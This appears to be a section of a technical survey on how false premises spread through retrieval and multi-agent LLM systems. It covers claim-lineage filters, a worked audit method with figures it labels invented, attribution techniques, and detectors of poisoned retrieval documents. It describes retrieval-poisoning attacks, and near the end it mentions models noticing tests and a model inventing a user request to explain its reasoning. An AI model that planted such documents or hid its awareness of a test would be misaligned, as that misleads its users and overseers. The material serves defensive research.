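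This record works well for true updates once someone has identified the wrong assumption. A contradiction alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong, as Gärdenfors's example of the black swan illustrates. Keeping the record can also take a lot of computing resources, because the number of possible sets of assumptions doubles with each new assumption.

The larger obstacle for language models is that their written reasoning doesn't reliably list the reasons for their conclusions. Retraction also requires links to source documents, which an index such as LightRAG's doesn't keep.

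### Tracking claims between agents

Messages between agents are easier to track because each one is a separate piece of text. Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts every message before the next agent reads it. The layer splits the message into single claims and compares them with a lineage graph, a record of earlier claims, where they came from and how they support or contradict one another. Each new claim gets one of three labels:

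- **Green** if it follows from claims that the layer has already confirmed. The layer passes it on.
- **Red** if it contradicts a confirmed claim. The layer blocks the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- **Yellow** if it does neither. What happens next depends on the operating mode.

Speed mode, which uses the fewest resources, passes yellow claims on with a warning, without verifying them. Balanced mode verifies yellow claims only from agents in influential positions, such as those that combine other agents' work, and Strict mode verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer looks for evidence in a knowledge base and uses a model to judge it. The claim turns green if confirmed and red if refuted. If an agent keeps resubmitting a red claim, the layer eventually removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through.

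The researchers tested the layer in three frameworks, using the plain, policy-style and security-style messages from their attack experiments. They compared it with agents that review their own messages and with AGrail, an existing tool that screens whole messages:

| Defence | False claim kept out of the final result | Usable result without the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
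|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim lineage, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim lineage, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim lineage, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail kept out most of the false claims but usually stopped the team from finishing its work. The lineage layer avoided this by removing individual claims rather than whole messages. Its Strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as its Speed mode for a five-point improvement.

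Speed mode prevented final adoption in an average of 89% of runs across nine combinations of framework and attack, which the paper's abstract describes as "at least 89%". The lowest rate was 58.3%, for a policy-style message in LangGraph. The average also includes plain claims, which rarely succeed even without a defence. Across the six combinations with a disguised claim, the average is about 86%.

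Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer in Strict mode. With no defence at all, only 2.2% of runs kept the false claim out:

| Part removed | False claim kept out | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Blocking and rollback | 3.1% | 34,991 |

Without blocking and rollback, the layer was almost useless, even though it still screened and verified claims and used more tokens than the other two reduced versions. Detecting a false claim does not reliably contain it unless the system also isolates the claim or sends it back.

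The rollback is narrower than a truth maintenance system's retraction. It returns a message before other agents read it, whereas the planner in the earlier example withdrew conclusions it had already drawn. The lineage graph has the links needed to trace later claims, and the researchers suggest using it to investigate past runs. But if the layer confirms a claim by mistake, the procedure has no step for withdrawing everything built on that claim.

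Such a mistake could also cause the layer to reject true claims. The layer labels a claim red if it contradicts a confirmed one, so if it had confirmed that the tower is in Rome, it would send "The tower is in Paris" back for correction. It would do the same with a true update to a confirmed fact. The experiments measured attacks with false claims and did not include such updates. The verification results also depend on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, and teams in practice may have nothing comparable for their own projects.

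### Which entry points the tests cover

Researchers have tested most of these designs on false premises from only one or two of the six entry points. In the table, "none" means that the studies in this section report no test, and "partly" means that they report a test of a related problem. The edit memories and CARE override facts that the model learned in ordinary training, but nobody planted those facts. CARE's Critic and the conformal filter also catch some of the system's own errors, but the researchers did not insert false steps. No reported test of these designs uses a false premise in the user's question.

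| Design | Edited weights | Training documents | User's question | Model's own reasoning | Retrieved documents | Agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG) | None | None | None | None | Yes, but not multi-hop | None |
| Edit memories (IRAKE, DecKER) | None | Partly | None | None | None | None |
| CARE | None | Partly | None | Partly | None | None |
| Conformal filtering | None | None | None | Partly | None | None |
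| Truth maintenance | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Claim lineage | None | None | None | None | None | Yes |

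## How to audit the spread of a false premise

An audit puts a known false premise into a system and measures how many conclusions change to match it. The result applies only to the entry point tested, so a team worried about false premises in both documents and agents' messages has to run the audit on each.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an auditor wants to test a travel assistant that searches for documents before it answers.

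1. **Choose a harmless false premise.** It should do no damage if it leaks out of the test, which rules out false drug doses and emergency numbers. Its consequences should also differ from the truth. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome is a poor choice, because France and Italy share a currency and drive on the same side of the road. "The Eiffel Tower is in London" works better. The auditor should use a disposable copy of the system, since an index or a shared memory can keep a claim after its source has gone.
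2. **List the consequences by distance.** The tower's country becomes the UK (one hop), cars outside it drive on the left (two hops), and the driver of a local taxi sits on the right (three hops). The list also needs facts that must not change, such as the tower's height and the currency of France. It should leave out anything that the premise doesn't settle.
3. **Run paired tests.** The auditor asks each question in a new conversation, with and without the premise, and repeats both versions because answers vary from run to run.
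4. **Count only the questions that the system answers correctly without the premise.** The other questions can't show whether the premise caused an error.
5. **Report reach at each distance.** If *S* is the set of questions at that distance that the system solved without the premise, and *I* is the set it answered as the premise implies, reach is |*S* ∩ *I*| / |*S*|. DRNoise's conditional deference is the same calculation for a false final answer.

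An incomplete change to the documents can spoil the comparison. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, in the documents that a model had retrieved and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, they concluded that it had answered from memory. At first they changed the text but not the titles, so a page titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the year. When they fixed this and dropped questions that contained the value, the share of answers that seemed to come from memory fell by roughly half.

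The size of the error also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An audit should therefore include false premises of varying plausibility.

With agents, an auditor may want to start both versions from the same point partway through a task. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that restoring a saved state doesn't guarantee this. They restored copies of 24 saved states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random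 numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would affect an agent's answers.

### Why a wrong answer is not enough

If the assistant says that the tower's ticket office takes dollars, the answer is wrong, but it doesn't follow from the premise that the tower is in London, which would imply pounds. The extra document may have confused the model.

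Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, measured the difference. They changed one fact in the documents that an agent had retrieved at its first, second or third hop, then let it continue searching the unaltered collection. They called an answer absorbed if it contained the false value, resisted if it was correct and derailed if it was wrong in another way:

| Hop changed | Cases | Absorbed | Resisted | Derailed |
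|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| Second | 168 | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| Third | 48 | 17% | 27% | 56% |

Counting every wrong answer as spread would give 29%, 30% and 73% instead of 10%, 12% and 17%. But the lower figures probably miss some spread. If an agent reads the wrong country in a document and then names that country's president, its answer follows from the false fact without containing it, and this scoring would label it derailed. Writing down the answers that the false fact implies before the test avoids both overcounting and undercounting.

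### Two controls

To measure how much any strange statement disrupts the system, the auditor replaces the test premise with an unrelated false one, such as "The Colosseum is in Madrid", and asks the same questions about the tower. The unrelated premise should not change any of the answers.

To test whether the system takes up new facts, the auditor can give it a true premise of the same form as the false one. The premise should be new to the system, such as the location of a museum that opened after the model's training ended. The system can't answer questions about the museum before it gets the premise, so the auditor instead checks that it knows the other facts in the reasoning chain, such as the currency of the museum's country.

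### A worked audit with invented numbers

A company could test its travel assistant with 120 false premises, each placing a different landmark in the wrong country. It would add one document for each premise and ask one question at each distance from the premise. Using many landmarks matters because 120 questions about a single tower could all go wrong for the same reason.

| Distance | Solved without the premise | Changed to the implied answer | Other wrong answers | Reach | 95% range |
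|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 100 | 62 | 8 | 62% | 52–72% |
| Two hops | 90 | 36 | 14 | 40% | 30–50% |
| Three hops | 80 | 16 | 20 | 20% | 11–29% |

For a reach of *p* over *n* questions, the approximate range is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At two hops, that is 0.4 ± 1.96√(0.4 × 0.6/90), or 0.4 ± 0.10.

With the unrelated false premises, the assistant gives the implied answer in 1, 0 and 1 of these cases, and other wrong answers in 6, 11 and 17. The premise therefore explains nearly all of the answers that match it, but most of the other errors would have happened with any odd document. With the true premises, reach is 85%, 68% and 52%, so the assistant resists false locations more than new true ones.

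Reach falls about as fast as it would if the assistant carried the premise across each hop with probability 0.62, since 0.62² is 0.38 and 0.62³ is 0.24. But the rows cover different landmarks, because fewer questions pass the filter at longer distances. The company should repeat the comparison using only the landmarks whose questions passed at all three distances.

Suppose the company then adds a safeguard and sees no failures in 300 new trials. The formula above would give a range of zero to zero, which is far too narrow. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The company therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that handled 10,000 affected questions a day would get about 100 of them wrong. In general, the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* trials without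 a failure is about 3/*n*.

### Removing a premise and running the system again

An auditor may also have to work backwards, from a wrong conclusion to the premise behind it. A common method removes one part of the input at a time and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for one part, *c*ᵢ, as

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*Y* | *C*, *X*) − log *p*(*Y* | *C* without *c*ᵢ, *X*)

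where *Y* is the answer, *X* the question and *C* the full set of documents.

For example, suppose one document places the tower in London and the model answers "pounds" with probability 0.8. If removing the document lowers the probability to 0.05, the score is log 16, or about 2.8, which identifies the document as the source. But if two documents contain the claim, removing either one leaves the other. The probability might fall only to 0.78, giving each document a score of 0.03, so neither appears to have much effect on the answer.

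Scoring parts of the input one at a time can miss a repeated premise, a weakness that *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines. Removing several parts together can reveal the premise, but 20 documents form more than a million possible groups. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) measures the effect of removing the *k* highest-scoring sources at once, which helps only if both copies of the premise are among them. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) warns that faster approximations can also fail when parts of the input interact.

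A model's memory can act as another copy. Abbas and colleagues tested whether removal scores could show if an answer came from the documents or from memory. Across six models, the scores reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Replacing the premise often works better than deleting it. If the auditor changes "London" to "Madrid" in every document and the answer changes from pounds to euros, the answer depended on the documents. Citations are a poor substitute for this test. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues studied, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory cited a retrieved document, even though the value no longer appeared in any document.

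### Detecting false documents from inside the model

Two methods from 2026 look for signs of planted documents in a model's internal calculations. TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, introduced in June, runs before the model answers:

1. For each document, it calculates how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It keeps the five most influential tokens, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question.
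2. It selects the words and phrases that recur across several documents.
3. It repeats the calculation with each of these as the target text, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across documents.

The researchers wrote five false documents for each question, and the system retrieved five documents in total. With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of the poisoned searches and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models and three datasets. It also found at least part of the attacker's chosen answer 81% of the time.

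At those rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 100 of 100,000 searches were poisoned, TRACE would catch about 88 attacks and raise about 13,100 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screen. TRACE also flags honest agreement as an attack, with a false alarm rate of 39% on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. It can miss a single false document, like the summaries in DRNoise, because the claim doesn't recur, and it may also miss paraphrased claims.

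D-SCAN, from August, looks at how the model divides its attention among documents while it writes. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, add up the attention that each document receives, divide by its length and convert the results to shares *w*ₖ. They then calculate the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *w*ₖ log *w*ₖ

If five documents receive equal shares of attention, the entropy is 1.61. If one document receives 80% and the others 5% each, it falls to 0.78. False documents tended to receive a large share, so low entropy is a warning sign. D-SCAN combines entropy with other attention measures in a simple classifier.

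The researchers replaced two of five documents with false ones and tested D-SCAN on three sets of multi-hop questions. Its AUROC was 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue, using ten generated answers per question. With one answer per question, the scores were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. Removing the document-level measures lowered the score most on 2Wiki, to 0.81, but by only about 0.03 on HotpotQA.

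D-SCAN could often detect an attack that had failed to change the answer. Poisoned answers had higher token probabilities than clean ones, so an auditor can't rely on low confidence to find them. But Ren and colleagues created the false documents with a single attack method, PoisonedRAG, so the scores may not apply to other falsehoods. A genuine document could also receive most of the attention if it were the only one that answered the question.

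### Finding the agent and the step

When several agents work on a task, the auditor may have only a log of the failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a test in which a model reads such a log and names the agent and step responsible. The target is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the target as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. An auditor looking for the source of a false premise needs the first definition. If a researcher agent introduces the premise at step 3 and a reviewer agent misses the last chance to catch it at step 7, the first definition can point to step 3 and the second to step 7.

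*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called EMFA. EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible. It traces the information used there back to earlier steps, then works forward to mark where an error entered, changed or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. A model then judges which of up to four suspected steps, if corrected, would have saved the task.

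| Method | Right agent, hand-built teams | Right step, hand-built teams | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| One reading of the full log | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA therefore usually finds the agent but misses the exact step at least half the time. Locating the error is hard partly because the labels are doubtful. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, and different repairs could each make the same run succeed.

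DoVer tests whether a message or plan caused a failure by editing it and rerunning the system from that point. In one agent framework, this turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes. But a rerun can also succeed by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if any of several replacements makes the run succeed. If an ordinary rerun has a 20% chance of success, at least one of five reruns will succeed 67% of the time. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) includes a useful control, which gives the same generic recheck instruction for a random step or the last one.

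Rerunning the agent can also identify the wrong hop. Pothuru and colleagues restored the clean documents one hop at a time, starting with the first, and looked for the repair that corrected the answer. In 51 failures where the false fact was at the second hop, they identified that hop 59% of the time when they kept the later searches fixed, but only 14% of the time when they let the agent redo them. This is probably because redoing everything after the first hop also replaced the false document at the second, so repairing the first hop appeared to fix the error. A model that only read the log identified the correct hop 49% of the time, and the difference from 59% could be due to chance. These methods had access to the correct answer, which an auditor may not have.

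Planting errors in successful runs gives more certain labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs made this way. But planted errors can be easy to recognize. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in two of Who&When Pro's agent systems, a simple classifier reading each step's reasoning on its own could find the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one system, the written reasoning always stopped at the error. Models trained on those runs scored nearly 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. On another test set, a word-based classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. A tracing method tested only on planted errors may therefore do much worse on real failures.

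### Logging changes of belief

Tracing a false premise would be easier if the system recorded each premise on accepting it. Li, Wang and colleagues proposed such a log in October 2026 in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. In their proposal, when an agent reads something new, a model extracts the claim, its supporting evidence and how the claim would change what the agent treats as true. The system then checks the sources and decides whether to accept the change, limit its size, hold it for verification or reject it. The log contains the evidence, the checks, the decision and earlier changes to the same claim. Several documents or messages with a common origin count as one source.

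The proposal also limits how far a single update can move the strength of a belief:

*B* = η*Q*(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)

Here, *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, *r* is the signs of pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η is a scale set by the developer. The more uncertain an agent is, the less it may change its mind, although evidence should normally move an uncertain belief more than a firm one. This could slow down correct updates.

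The main evidence is a test in which GPT-4o-mini faced 240 attacks, each lasting four rounds. It accepted 74 unsafe changes without protection, 24 with a list of trusted origins and none with the full system. Turning off the checks for shared origins and accumulated changes brought the number back to 74. The full system also allowed all 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved.

These results are promising, but the attacks were designed around repeated sources and gradual changes, which are what the two checks look for. The researchers have not yet tested forged records of origin. In a separate test of 400 attacks through tools and memory, both the proposed system and a simple list of trusted tools blocked every attack. Li and colleagues also estimate that, even with zero failures in 240 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.58%.

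Such a log could help an auditor trace a wrong currency back to the document about London, as a replay of claim lineage could, but it would cover only the claims that the model extracted.

### What an audit can't see

A system can use a premise without mentioning it, so searching its logs for the premise will miss many cases. In Pothuru and colleagues' tests, 301 cases included a later search query, but the changed fact appeared in such a query in only 19 of them. A paired test can detect unstated reliance on a premise, but only if that reliance changes an answer.

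A model's written reasoning can name the wrong cause. In one case, a model accounted for a planted concept by inventing a request from the user. An auditor can use this reasoning to decide what to test next but shouldn't treat it as proof. Internal measures such as the falsity readout don't depend on what the model writes, but the auditor still needs to check them against the model's behaviour.

Two people can estimate how many consequences of the false premise they have missed by listing them separately. If one lists 40, the other lists 30 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20, or 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 are missing. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but both people will think of the obvious consequences, so the true total is probably higher.

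**Models that notice the test.** When Abbas and colleagues changed facts in retrieved documents, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reported the false value, gave the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong in 26% of cases. Each of the other five models did this in less than 1% of cases. An audit should count such objections separately, since a scoring rule that checks only for the true or false value can't classify them. If a model notices the test and says nothing, its answers may look the same as those of a model that would reject the premise in ordinary use. Less famous subjects and more plausible premises make a test harder to notice, but a model may still notice it.
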